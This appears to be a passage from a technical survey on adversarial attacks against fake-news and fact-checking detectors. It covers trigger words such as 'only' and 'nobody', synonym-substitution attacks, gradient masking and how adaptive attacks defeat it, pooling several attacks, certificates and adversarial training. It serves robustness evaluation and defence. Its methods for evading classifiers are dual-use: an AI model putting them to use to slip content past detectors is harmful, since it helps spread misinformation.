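Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, attacked a fact-checking detector with universal triggers and checked how the triggers changed the claims. The detector was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on FEVER, the collection of claims and Wikipedia evidence that Abdelnabi and Fritz also used. It classified each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. Each trigger was a single word placed in front of the claim. The attackers found these words by averaging HotFlip's estimate over many claims.

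They ran the search twice. The first run looked only for words that moved the detector towards the wanted verdict. The second added a model that rates the similarity of two sentences on a scale of about 0 to 5, and penalised words that made the claim less similar to the original. In effect, it minimised

$$0.6\,L_{\text{verdict}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{similarity}}.$$

With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting word. The table gives the detector's F1 on each type of claim, averaged over the ten best triggers, so a lower F1 means a stronger attack.

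| Correct verdict | Wanted verdict | No trigger | Verdict only | Verdict and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Supported | Not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Refuted | Supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Refuted | Not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| Not enough information | Refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| Not enough information | Supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

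The fall from 0.938 to 0.060 overstates how badly the detector failed, because "refuted" was often the right answer for the changed claims. Atanasova and colleagues listed the three best triggers for each of the six rows, and 8 of these 18 were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Putting "nobody" in front of a true claim will often make it false. The strongest trigger, "only", cut F1 to 0.014. It isn't one of the eight negations, but it can also make a true claim false. Cyprus is a tourist destination, for example, but "only Cyprus is a tourist destination" is false.

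With the similarity objective, average F1 on supported claims fell only to 0.702. The paper reports one negation among the 18 best triggers in its main text and two in its appendix, presumably "never" and "didn", a fragment of "didn't". "Never" alone still cut F1 to 0.048. If the average covers ten triggers, F1 averaged about 0.77 for the other nine, so the one very strong trigger found with the similarity objective was again a word that reverses the claim.

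These results don't show what share of the original attack was invalid. Atanasova and colleagues didn't ask people to relabel the claims that contained triggers, and they only hypothesize that the change of meaning explains part of the effect. The similarity objective may also have excluded some valid triggers. Even so, 0.060 is a poor estimate of how the detector performs on claims whose correct label hasn't changed.

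The most dramatic figure is also for a different error from the one that someone spreading misinformation needs, which is a refuted claim passing as supported. For that error, F1 fell only from 0.846 to 0.749, even without the similarity objective. The three best triggers were "some", "Sometimes" and "Some", which soften a claim. A few of the claims that passed may therefore have become harder to refute, so even this modest drop may overstate the detector's errors.

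Adding a trigger word to the front of a claim usually makes it nonsensical. Atanasova and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write whole claims from a piece of evidence and five trigger words. They kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and a separate model classified it as having the intended label. They collected 156 such claims from each run of the search.

The paper reports that the detector did 38.4% worse on claims built from the original triggers and 23.8% worse on those from the similarity run. Its F1 score was 0.866 on ordinary claims, 0.534 on the first set and 0.635 on the second. The 0.534 fits the reported drop, but 0.635 is a drop of about 27%, not 23.8%.

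The claims often lost their intended label. When Atanasova and colleagues compared the intended labels with those that annotators chose, the macro-F1 was 56.6 out of 100 for the original triggers and 60.7 for the similarity run. The annotators apparently put 85 of the 156 claims from the original triggers under "not enough information", although only 52 were intended to have that label. They also found the task difficult. Their agreement on the label was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and a third annotator settled the disputes.

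The detector seems to have been scored against the annotators' labels, so changed labels probably don't explain its errors on these claims. Some of the claims would still be useless to an attacker. For example, the evidence may well refute "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", but that claim is unlikely to mislead anybody. The experiment also produced new claims instead of disguising existing ones, so it can't show whether an attacker could keep a particular false message and get it past the detector.

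### Fixed limits on similarity

Most attack programs check meaning automatically. They compute a list of numbers for the old word or sentence and another for the new one, then reject the change if the two lists are not similar enough. A common measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In the toy example from the previous section, the original word was at (1, 0). The word at (0.8, 0.2) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to it, and the word at (0.2, 0.4) has one of 0.45. An attack with a limit of 0.5 could use only the word at (0.8, 0.2).

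Przybyła and colleagues object that there is no easy way to choose a limit that guarantees the same label, especially for something as subtle as credibility. The trigger study's results support this objection. Its similarity model gave unaltered claims an average score of 5.13, slightly above the nominal maximum. Claims with "nothing" in front averaged 4.29 and those with "nobody" averaged 4.17, so a limit of 4 would have accepted both words on average. A limit high enough to exclude "only", above 4.63, would also exclude "her", an apparently harmless trigger that averaged 4.51.

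*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that attacks also often replace part of a name, which can change the meaning drastically. Dyrmishi and colleagues reproduce an example from an earlier study, a fake-news item whose altered version mentions a "Donald Hobo". That version got past the detector but would have been of little use to the item's author.

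### The BODEGA score

Przybyła and colleagues avoid choosing a limit. They count only changes that flip the detector's decision, then use similarity to grade them:

$$\text{score} = \text{flip} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}.$$

The flip is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that engineers developed to grade machine-generated text against a reference. Its training included examples of contradiction, so it should respond to an added "not" better than a simple count of shared words would. Character similarity is

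$$1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

where "edits" is the smallest number of single characters to add, remove or replace.

For the propaganda sentence in which BERT-ATTACK changed "Despite" to "Given", the decision flipped, so the first factor is 1. Turning one word into the other takes six edits, because the "i" and the final "e" can stay. The original sentence has 131 characters, which gives a character similarity of $1 - 6/131 \approx 0.954$. If the semantic similarity is 0.90 (an assumed value), the score is

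$$1 \times 0.90 \times 0.954 \approx 0.86.$$

The score for a whole attack is the average over all items, with zeros for failures. If an attack flips four out of five items at 0.86 each, its score is 0.69. An attack that flips fewer items but changes them more faithfully can get the same average as one that flips more. For example, an attack could score 0.43 by flipping half the items at 0.86 each or all of them at 0.43, so Przybyła and colleagues also report the components of the score separately.

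The film claim shows that an edit can change the facts and still get a high score. Changing 1986 to 1987 makes a true claim false but alters only one of its 48 characters, so the character similarity is at least 0.979. If we again assume a semantic similarity of 0.90, the score would be 0.88, higher than for "Given".

BODEGA's semantic score is also less reliable for long texts because it averages similarity over sentences. If an edit reverses one sentence in a 20-sentence article and BLEURT gives that sentence 0.30, the average is still 0.965. Such a high score may be reasonable for a detector that judges a whole article's style, but not if the reversed sentence contained the only false claim.

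Przybyła and colleagues checked their score by hand. They took the 20 best-scoring examples from each of their four tasks, all from BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM, and judged that 82.5% kept enough of the original meaning. Eight of the failures were in rumour detection, five in fact checking, one in news and none in propaganda. Rumour threads lose their meaning easily because the replies often drift away from the topic, so changing a word or two of the first post can change what the whole thread is about.

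In 13 of the 20 news examples, the meaning changed only in a few minor sentences. One changed the location of the Syrian army's advance from "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo". Przybyła and colleagues counted this as a success because the rest of the article still carried its message. That makes sense for this task, where the correct label depends on the outlet's bias, but the same edit could fail in a fact-checking test. Since these examples had the highest scores, the share of valid ones is probably lower among the rest.

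The score can also be too low for a paraphrase that keeps the message but shares few characters with the original. If its character similarity is 0.4, it can't score above 0.4 however faithful it is. BODEGA's one whole-sentence paraphraser, SCPN, scored between 0.00 and 0.11 on average, but its semantic similarity was also low, so many of its paraphrases may have been bad. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the factors differently for each kind of text, which would require a study of the changes people accept.

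### What people make of the changed texts

Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms had preserved the meaning of the original texts. One attack was TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), and the other used a genetic algorithm. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4, the rating for "agree". In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

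Whether judges think a changed text keeps its meaning can depend on how the question is worded. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, two judges per task said whether the original and altered sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. For misinformation, a better question would be whether the new text makes the same false claim.

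They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that its changes preserved the meaning. This required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews, and from 87–95% to 5–15% on four other datasets. The word-similarity limit mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on the long reviews to 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

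The same study shows how loose limits can make one attack look better than another. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack, but it allowed replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Under identical limits, the genetic attack's search did slightly better, though it needed far more queries.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger test, with 378 participants, more than 3,000 texts and nine attacks that replace words. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the one in the dataset. That figure somewhat overstates the attacks' effect, because participants also disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate. For two attacks, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the dataset's label only 55.4% of the time,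 close to the 50% expected from guessing. The number of changed words made no difference to validity, so limiting the number of edits would not have made the altered texts more valid.

They also tested whether people noticed the changes. Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. They were most suspicious of unclear texts. However, the questionnaire told participants that some texts might be altered and asked them to judge whether they were. People scrolling through posts get no such prompt, so the figures probably overstate how often ordinary readers would notice.

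Other human checks have been more favourable to the attacks. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports that judges correctly classified 94% of altered film reviews, and 91% of altered sentence pairs in a task much like the verifier's in fact checking. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that its automatic similarity scores generally agreed with human judgements of meaning, although every attack it tested lost some of the original sentiment in exchange for more success. However, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) found that four widely used replacement methods produced many invalid words, and that the usual automatic checks were very poor at catching them.

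Part of the disagreement comes from the task. A film review usually expresses its opinion several times, so one bad synonym rarely changes the label. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews the dataset's label, close to the 88.8% for unaltered ones. But when *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on judging whether two questions mean the same thing, human accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". A factual claim is more like these questions than a film review, since a single name, number or verb can decide whether it is true. None of these human studies tested misinformation directly. The closest evidence is BODEGA's very small sample of 20 fact-checking examples, 5 of which were failures.

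Researchers still use automatic checks of whether an edit kept the meaning of a text. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on LLMs that review scientific papers, treats similarity scores above 0.98 as evidence that edits by TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK did. Such scores may be good enough to compare versions of an attack, but they can't establish that a claim is still false.

### Why strict limits can hide real attacks

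Raising the limits can also exclude effective attacks. Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler lowered the attack's success rate by more than 70 percentage points, yet the people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study nearly always gave TextFooler's reviews the original label. Many of the excluded texts were therefore probably clumsy or slightly different in meaning but still carried the same opinion. An evaluator who used only the strict version would conclude that the classifier was fairly robust, even though an attacker who cared only about the overall opinion could still fool it most of the time.

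Someone spreading a rumour may have similarly low standards. The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied cropped and blurred images without trying to hide it. Morris and colleagues mention illegal copies of PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the document and don't mind as long as they can read it. People who already believe a rumour might tolerate odd spelling in the same way. The rumour's author may not need to keep the original message if another false claim about the same event would cause as much alarm.

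This is a good argument for relaxing the conditions on readability and conspicuousness. It doesn't justify counting a text that has become true as a successful attack, because a detector that accepts a true text has made no error. Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to state which system they are testing and to justify their criteria for that system. For a misinformation detector, an evaluator could report success rates under several limits on wording and require under all of them that the text's correct label stay the same.

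People would have to check that label against the evidence, with unaltered items mixed in to measure ordinary disagreement. Suppose an attack flips the verdict on 80 out of 100 false posts, and annotators decide that 60 of the 80 are still false. The raw success rate is 80%, but only 60% of the posts have a confirmed adversarial example. The true figure may be higher, because most attacks stop at the first version that flips the verdict and may miss a valid one. The evaluator should therefore resume the search for the 20 rejected posts.

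## Why robustness tests give the attacker full access

An evaluator who resumes the search for those 20 posts has to decide how much the simulated attacker knows about the detector. Most robustness tests give the attacker its architecture and parameters, although Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign that real attackers compute gradients. The choice makes sense given what the tests are meant to measure.

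### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly under every allowed change. For $n$ items $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

Here $A(x_i)$ contains the allowed versions of item $i$, including the unchanged one, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, the detector gets no credit for an item if it misjudges any allowed version. Suppose four posts have five allowed versions each, and the detector gets 18 of the 20 versions right. Its average accuracy is 90%, but if the two errors fall on different posts, its robust accuracy is 50%.

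Random testing easily misses rare errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an adversary searching for one may find it quickly.

Evaluators can rarely compute $R$ exactly, because even a 20-word post can have quadrillions of versions. Attacks give an upper bound on it. Each adversarial example removes one item from the count, but a failed search doesn't show that an item belongs in the count.

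### The argument for full access

An operator can't predict what attackers will learn about a detector while it is in service, and the cases of NeuralHash and Magika show that parameters do get out. Carlini and colleagues therefore apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. They accept a small secret, such as a key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it through queries. A detector's parameters meet neither condition well. Replacing them requires retraining, and if the detector is built on an unchanged public encoder, attackers can recover its final layer from exact scores, as the earlier calculation with 769 unknowns showed.

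The next step is that knowledge does not limit what an attacker can submit. Anything that someone without the parameters could post, someone with them could post too. A white-box attacker can even ignore the gradients and run a query attack on a private copy of the detector, with no query budget. Suppose a less informed attacker would find only the versions in some set $B(x)$, which is part of $A(x)$. Then

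$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y] \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y],$$

so the detector's accuracy under the weaker attack can't be lower than its robust accuracy. If no allowed change flips the verdict, it makes no difference who is looking.

Carlini and colleagues point out that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse. By the same logic, a detector that fails a white-box test may still withstand attackers who lack its parameters. The implication also holds only if both attackers may make the same changes. A detector that passes a test in which a white-box attacker swaps characters may still fail against someone who has an LLM rewrite the whole post.

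To measure robust accuracy, an evaluator has to find the worst version of each text, and gradients make that search much faster. HotFlip, for example, needs a few hundred passes through the detector, while an exhaustive search at each step would need millions. Robust accuracy itself is the same whether or not anyone can compute the gradients.

Full access is also practical when an operator tests its own detector, because the operator already has the parameters. Withholding them from the simulated attacker would save no effort and would weaken the test. An outside auditor may get only query access, and will then probably report a looser upper bound on the detector's robustness.

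Robust accuracy still isn't the right measure for every purpose. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a particular spam filter against attackers who can't access the model should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. An operator who wants to know how many false posts will get through next month needs to estimate what attackers will actually do.

The weakest step in the argument for full access is the assumption that gradients help find the worst case. They often do, but some detectors have gradients that don't help find inputs that fool them. A white-box test can make such a detector look more robust than a test with no access would.

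### Gradient masking

The toy detector flags a post when $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ is above 0. The false post at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ has $z = 1.4$, so the detector flags it. An attacker can see from the gradient of the loss that reducing $x_1$, the loaded wording, would lower $z$.

Now suppose an engineer multiplies $z$ by 100 before converting it to a score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100z}}.$$

Every verdict stays the same, because $100z$ is positive exactly when $z$ is. But the post's score now differs from 1 by only about $10^{-61}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the gradient becomes (0, 0). PGD uses the sign of each slope to decide which way to move each number, so when both slopes are zero it never leaves the starting point. The evaluator would record a failed attack and might call the detector robust, even though the post still passes once $x_1$ falls below 0.3.

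This is gradient masking. The detector has as many adversarial examples as before, but the usual way of finding them no longer works. An attacker who sees only verdicts would find one by softening the wording step by step. An attacker with the parameters can do better by computing the gradient of $z$ instead of the gradient of the loss. The gradient of $z$ is (2, −1), which again points in the right direction.

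Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A leading machine-learning conference had accepted all nine that year, and their designers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each of the seven, within the limits on image changes that its designers had set, and defeated six completely and one partially. The table shows four of these seven defences. Their tests used different image datasets and limits, so the rows aren't comparable.

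| Defence | What blocks the gradient | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Each pixel value becomes a string of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | Steps without a gradient, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | A fresh random choice at each use | 32.8% | 0% |
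| PixelDefend | A long computation that "cleans" the picture first | 46% | 9% |

Three techniques were enough. Where a step $g$ has no useful gradient but leaves its input almost unchanged, the attacker runs it as usual and pretends, when computing the gradient, that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \ \text{evaluated at} \ g(x).$$

A spelling corrector in front of a text detector, for example, would have no gradient, but it leaves most words alone, so the detector's gradient at the corrected text is a fair approximation of the gradient at the original. Where the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. The paper that introduced random resizing as a defence had called a similar attack "computationally impossible". Where a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other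 variables, or replaces the chain with a simpler approximation when computing the gradient.

Thermometer encoding shows how masking can make a classifier less robust. Its designers trained the classifier on adversarial examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so the classifier learned to resist only that attack. Its accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with nearly 50% for ordinary adversarial training without the encoding.

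Detectors with several components can mask gradients without anyone intending it, as with the document-selecting detector described earlier. A failed gradient attack on such a system is very weak evidence of robustness.

### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

Five symptoms of masking follow from the idea that more information, more effort and more freedom should never make an attack worse. Athalye and colleagues tell evaluators to suspect masked gradients if

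- a single gradient step succeeds more often than many small steps,
- an attack without gradients beats one with them,
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some items,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or
- a larger limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second symptom in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made on another model cut its accuracy to 67%, but their white-box attack left it at 80%. The last symptom appeared in the 2025 test of image detectors described earlier, in which the detectors flagged fewer real pictures when the limit was larger.

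Most of these checks also apply to text. An attack that is allowed to replace every word of a post can turn it into a text that the detector passes, so if the attack fails on some posts, its search is faulty. *May I have your Attention?* found that GCG did no better with gradients than without them, which should also make an evaluator suspect the search.

Carlini and colleagues add checks on the attack's search. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the search stopped too early. An evaluator should also try transferring adversarial examples from a similar model, and try an attack that uses only the detector's verdicts, because a defence has fewer ways to block that attack by accident. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences fail some of them.

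Above all, they ask for an adaptive attack, one designed after studying the particular defence. Running published attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. In the toy example, the adaptive attack meant noticing the factor of 100 and using $z$. They see very little use in a test against an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists.

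Even designers who try to attack their own defence tend to stop too soon. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had all attempted adaptive attacks, and got around every one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yet tests of text detectors often run a ready-made set of published attacks, which gives a valid but perhaps very loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

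Designers have an incentive to stop looking for attacks on their own defences early. They also face the harder task, because supporting a claim of robustness means ruling out every attack, and a single working attack refutes it. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the higher standard has greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gain attention, and adversarial training is one of the few methods that have kept any advantage.

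### Why evaluators should pool several attacks

Suppose a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 items correctly. An attack that only queries the detector flips 300 of these, and a gradient attack flips 500. If the evaluator reports only the stronger attack, 400 items are still classified correctly, so accuracy under attack is 40%. But if the two attacks together flip 560 distinct items, only 340 survive both, and robust accuracy is at most 34%.

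The calculation takes the best attack for each item and then averages over the items. With $a(x)$ for the version that attack $a$ produces, the pooled figure is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{a} \; \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Averaging first and then picking the strongest attack gives the higher figure of 40%. The evaluator therefore needs a record of which items each attack flipped. With only the totals of 300 and 500, the number of distinct items flipped could be anywhere from 500 to 800, which puts the pooled accuracy anywhere from 40% down to 10%.

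Here both attacks succeeded on 240 items, only the gradient attack on another 260, and only the query attack on another 60. Those 60 show that the gradient search missed adversarial examples that exist. They aren't a reason to deny the attacker full access, because an attacker with the parameters could have run the query attack too. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such cases unless something has masked the gradients. For text, another, more ordinary explanation is that HotFlip's estimates can be wrong for distant words.

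*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared the influential phrases an attacker can find with and without access to a text classifier's parameters. The first method used the parameters to compute gradients for the training texts and collected the phrases on which the predictions depended most. The second, which didn't need the parameters, replaced one word at a time with blanks and recorded how much the score changed. About 80% of the phrases were the same. Only the gradient method found "disappointed" and "terrible" in product reviews, and only the blanking method found "beautiful" and "charming" in film reviews. All four words worked in attacks.

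The test is imperfect support for pooling. Liang and colleagues compared lists of phrases rather than lists of flipped items, and they wrote many of the altered texts partly by hand. Their attacker without access to the parameters still had the training texts and the scores, which makes it a grey-box attacker. They concluded that the two methods were about equally effective, and on the largest dataset the search took 116 hours with gradients and 107 without. Still, each method found usable words that the other missed, even on these simple classifiers.

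The rewriting experiments in *MANTIS* give better evidence because their results are counts of articles. Before any training, the open model Llama-3.1-8B changed from a right to a wrong verdict on roughly 310 entertainment news articles under at least one of three rewrites. For 165 of them, only one rewrite caused the error: the change of style for 41, of emotion for 42 and of the way the article addressed its readers for 82. An evaluator who tried only the most effective kind of rewrite would have missed at least 83 articles. None of these rewrites used gradients, but the same arithmetic applies when pooling attacks that do.

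A recent classifier from computer security shows what is lost without pooling. *WADBERT* (Luo and Zhao, 2026) describes a detector of malicious web requests that builds on two BERT-style encoders, and tests it against five attacks. Four used no gradients, and the fifth, A2T-MLM, used them to choose which words to replace.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate, first dataset | Success rate, second dataset |
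|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 15.83% | 18.60% |
| BERT-ATTACK | No | 16.62% | 26.50% |
| BAE-R | No | 20.73% | 22.86% |
| CLARE | No | 24.47% | 31.30% |
| A2T-MLM | Yes | 35.10% | 36.30% |

The gradient attack was the strongest on both datasets. On the first, it also changed far less of each request than CLARE did (10.81% compared with 36.84%). Luo and Zhao suggest that using gradients helped the attack choose better words to replace. That may be right, but the attacks also draw their replacements from different sources, so the table doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. The similarity scores also don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid and malicious.

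A2T-MLM reduced the detector's accuracy on the first dataset from 99.7% to 64.7%, and the other attacks are reported separately. If A2T-MLM and CLARE had flipped entirely different requests, accuracy against the two combined would have been only about 40%. Zero accuracy against all five attacks combined is very unlikely, since attacks usually succeed on many of the same requests, but the published figures don't exclude it because the five success rates add up to more than 100%. Estimating how unlikely it is would require the per-request results.

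### Certificates

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. A certificate proves that no change within a stated set can flip the detector's verdict on a given item. Suppose 340 of 1,000 test items survive two attacks, and the evaluator can certify 200 of them. Robust accuracy is then between 20% and 34%. The other 140 items are unresolved because nobody has found an adversarial example for them or proved that none exists.

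Both bounds must refer to the same detector and the same allowed changes, and the upper bound holds only if the attacked items' original labels are still correct after the attack. If annotators rejected 60 of the 560 adversarial examples and the evaluator found no valid replacements, the upper bound would rise to 40%. If a certified item also appears on the list of successful attacks, there is a mistake somewhere.

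**Interval bounds** replace each number in a computation with its lowest and highest possible values. Take a one-word text whose embedding is $(e_1, e_2)$, and a detector that computes $z = e_1 + e_2 - 0.5$ and flags the text when $z$ is above 0. Let the original word be at (1, 0) and its only synonym at (0.8, 0.2). Then $e_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1, and $e_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible $z$ is

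$$0.8 + 0 - 0.5 = 0.3,$$

which is above 0, so no allowed word can get the text past the detector. In a neural network, the evaluator carries the two limits through every layer. This costs roughly as much as two forward passes, even for a post with quadrillions of possible versions.

However, the limits can be too wide. If we add a second synonym at (0.2, 0.8), $e_1$ can be as low as 0.2 and $e_2$ as low as 0, so the lowest possible $z$ is −0.3 and the proof fails. Yet the detector flags all three words, since each gives $z = 0.5$. The limits include the point (0.2, 0), where there is no word. This excess width tends to grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that provable methods often work only on networks designed for the purpose, and that the best unproven defences often had far greater estimated robustness.

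**Smoothing** changes the detector. In one version, the detector judges many copies of a post, each with most of the words hidden at random, and goes with the majority. Suppose each copy of a 20-word post shows four words. If an attacker replaces one word, it appears in only 20% of the copies, and the votes of the other 80% can't change. So if 80% of the copies voted "non-credible" before the attack, at least 60% still do. More generally, for a post of $L$ words with $k$ visible in each copy, the verdict is safe against $r$ replaced words if the majority's share $p$ satisfies

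$$p - \left(1 - \binom{L-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}\right) > \frac{1}{2}.$$

For two replaced words, the term in brackets is 0.37. The guaranteed share falls to 43%, and there is no certificate.

This works with any detector because it needs only the model's votes. But the certificate applies to the smoothed detector, not the original, and a detector that is given four words at a time will probably be less accurate, especially on factual claims. The evaluator also estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Other versions replace words with random synonyms instead of hiding them.

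A certificate covers only the changes it specifies. A proof about word substitutions doesn't cover inserted words, reordered sentences or paraphrases. If the proof relies on a list of synonyms, its value depends on the quality of that list. The masking version covers too many changes, because it allows any replacement word, including those that turn a false claim into a true one. A detector with this guarantee must keep its verdict even when someone corrects the one wrong word in a false claim, which should change the verdict.

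Attackers can also use changes outside the stated set. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues on certified image classifiers. The attack alters an image by more than the certified distance, but in ways people can't see, and the defence then certifies the wrong label. The certificate is still valid, because it guarantees only that small changes to the altered image won't change the label, not that the label is correct. For the same reason, certifying a set of test items proves nothing about future posts, a limit that Carlini and colleagues stress.

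### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss on the items as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y_i\big).$$

The toy post has $z = 1.4$ and a loss of 0.22. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, the worst version has $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, which gives $z = 0.8$ and a loss of 0.37. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. After each adjustment, a different version may be the worst one, so the search starts again.

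For images, engineers approximate the inner maximum with PGD. One of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined used this method and kept 47% accuracy at a limit of about 8/255. They found no sign that it masked gradients. They also cite evidence that training on one kind of change gives only limited robustness to others. Because a model can overfit to the attack used in training, Carlini and colleagues advise against testing with that attack alone.

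For text, the inner maximum takes a lot of computation because it requires a search over words. Character-level training only lowered HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 69%. Recent work on fake-news detectors avoids the search by preparing a few adversarial versions in advance. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026) do this for detectors that read an article together with its comments. They had three language models write malicious comments that distort facts, confuse the logic or play on emotions. After each round of training, they measured how vulnerable the detector was to each kind of comment and used more of whichever kind it was most vulnerable to in the next round. They report F1 scores up to 17.9% higher than competing methods.

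The reallocation is gentle. Each kind gets a share of the comments in proportion to its vulnerability score plus 1, so scores of 0.33, 0.53 and 0.75 lead to shares of 29%, 33% and 38%. The score itself has an odd property. It combines the detector's accuracy $a$ on one kind of comment with $q$, the typical probability it gives to the correct label:

$$-a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q).$$

The score is 0.33 whether $a$ and $q$ are both 0.9 or both 0.1. A kind of comment that nearly always fooled the detector could therefore be treated as no more urgent than one that hardly ever did. This may seldom happen in practice, since the accuracy of a detector with two labels should rarely fall far below 50% during training.

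*MANTIS*, from October 2026, chooses the worst version separately for each article. GPT-5-mini first rewrites every English training article in six ways: in the style of a mainstream newsroom or a tabloid, with neutral or stronger emotion, and as plain public information or as a text that seeks engagement. The instructions tell it to keep the facts. At each training step, the program computes the detector's loss on all six versions and keeps the highest. It then minimises

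$$\lambda\, L_{\text{original}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{worst}},$$

with $\lambda$ at about 0.7 so that the detector stays accurate on unchanged articles. Finding the worst of six texts takes six forward passes and no gradient with respect to the input.

The study's main measure, which pools attacks as described above, is the share of correctly classified articles whose classification changes under at least one of three test rewrites. The table gives the results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B on two collections, GossipCop (entertainment) and PolitiFact (politics).

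| Training | Flipped, GossipCop | Flipped, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 34.92% | 46.15% |
| Original articles only | 9.13% | 11.84% |
| Originals and a random rewrite | 8.95% | 9.83% |
| Originals and the worst rewrite | 5.06% | 7.51% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the original articles. On GossipCop, adding random rewrites made almost no further difference, but choosing the worst rewrite cut the remaining flips by nearly half. This is decent evidence for the maximum in the formula, at least on GossipCop, which has 1,584 test articles. PolitiFact has only 90, and the best rival method there, AdSent, had seven of its correct verdicts flipped (8.64%), compared with an average of about six for *MANTIS*.

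The flip rate can mislead when reported without the accuracy on unchanged articles. On GossipCop, Qwen2.5-7B, using only a prompt, had a flip rate of 10.34%, while a fine-tuned BERT had 17.79%. But Qwen classified only 54% of the original articles correctly, so it had few correct verdicts that could flip. Multiplying accuracy by the share not flipped gives the proportion of articles that each model classified correctly in all four versions. This was about 49% for Qwen, 62% for BERT and 75% for the detector with worst-case training.

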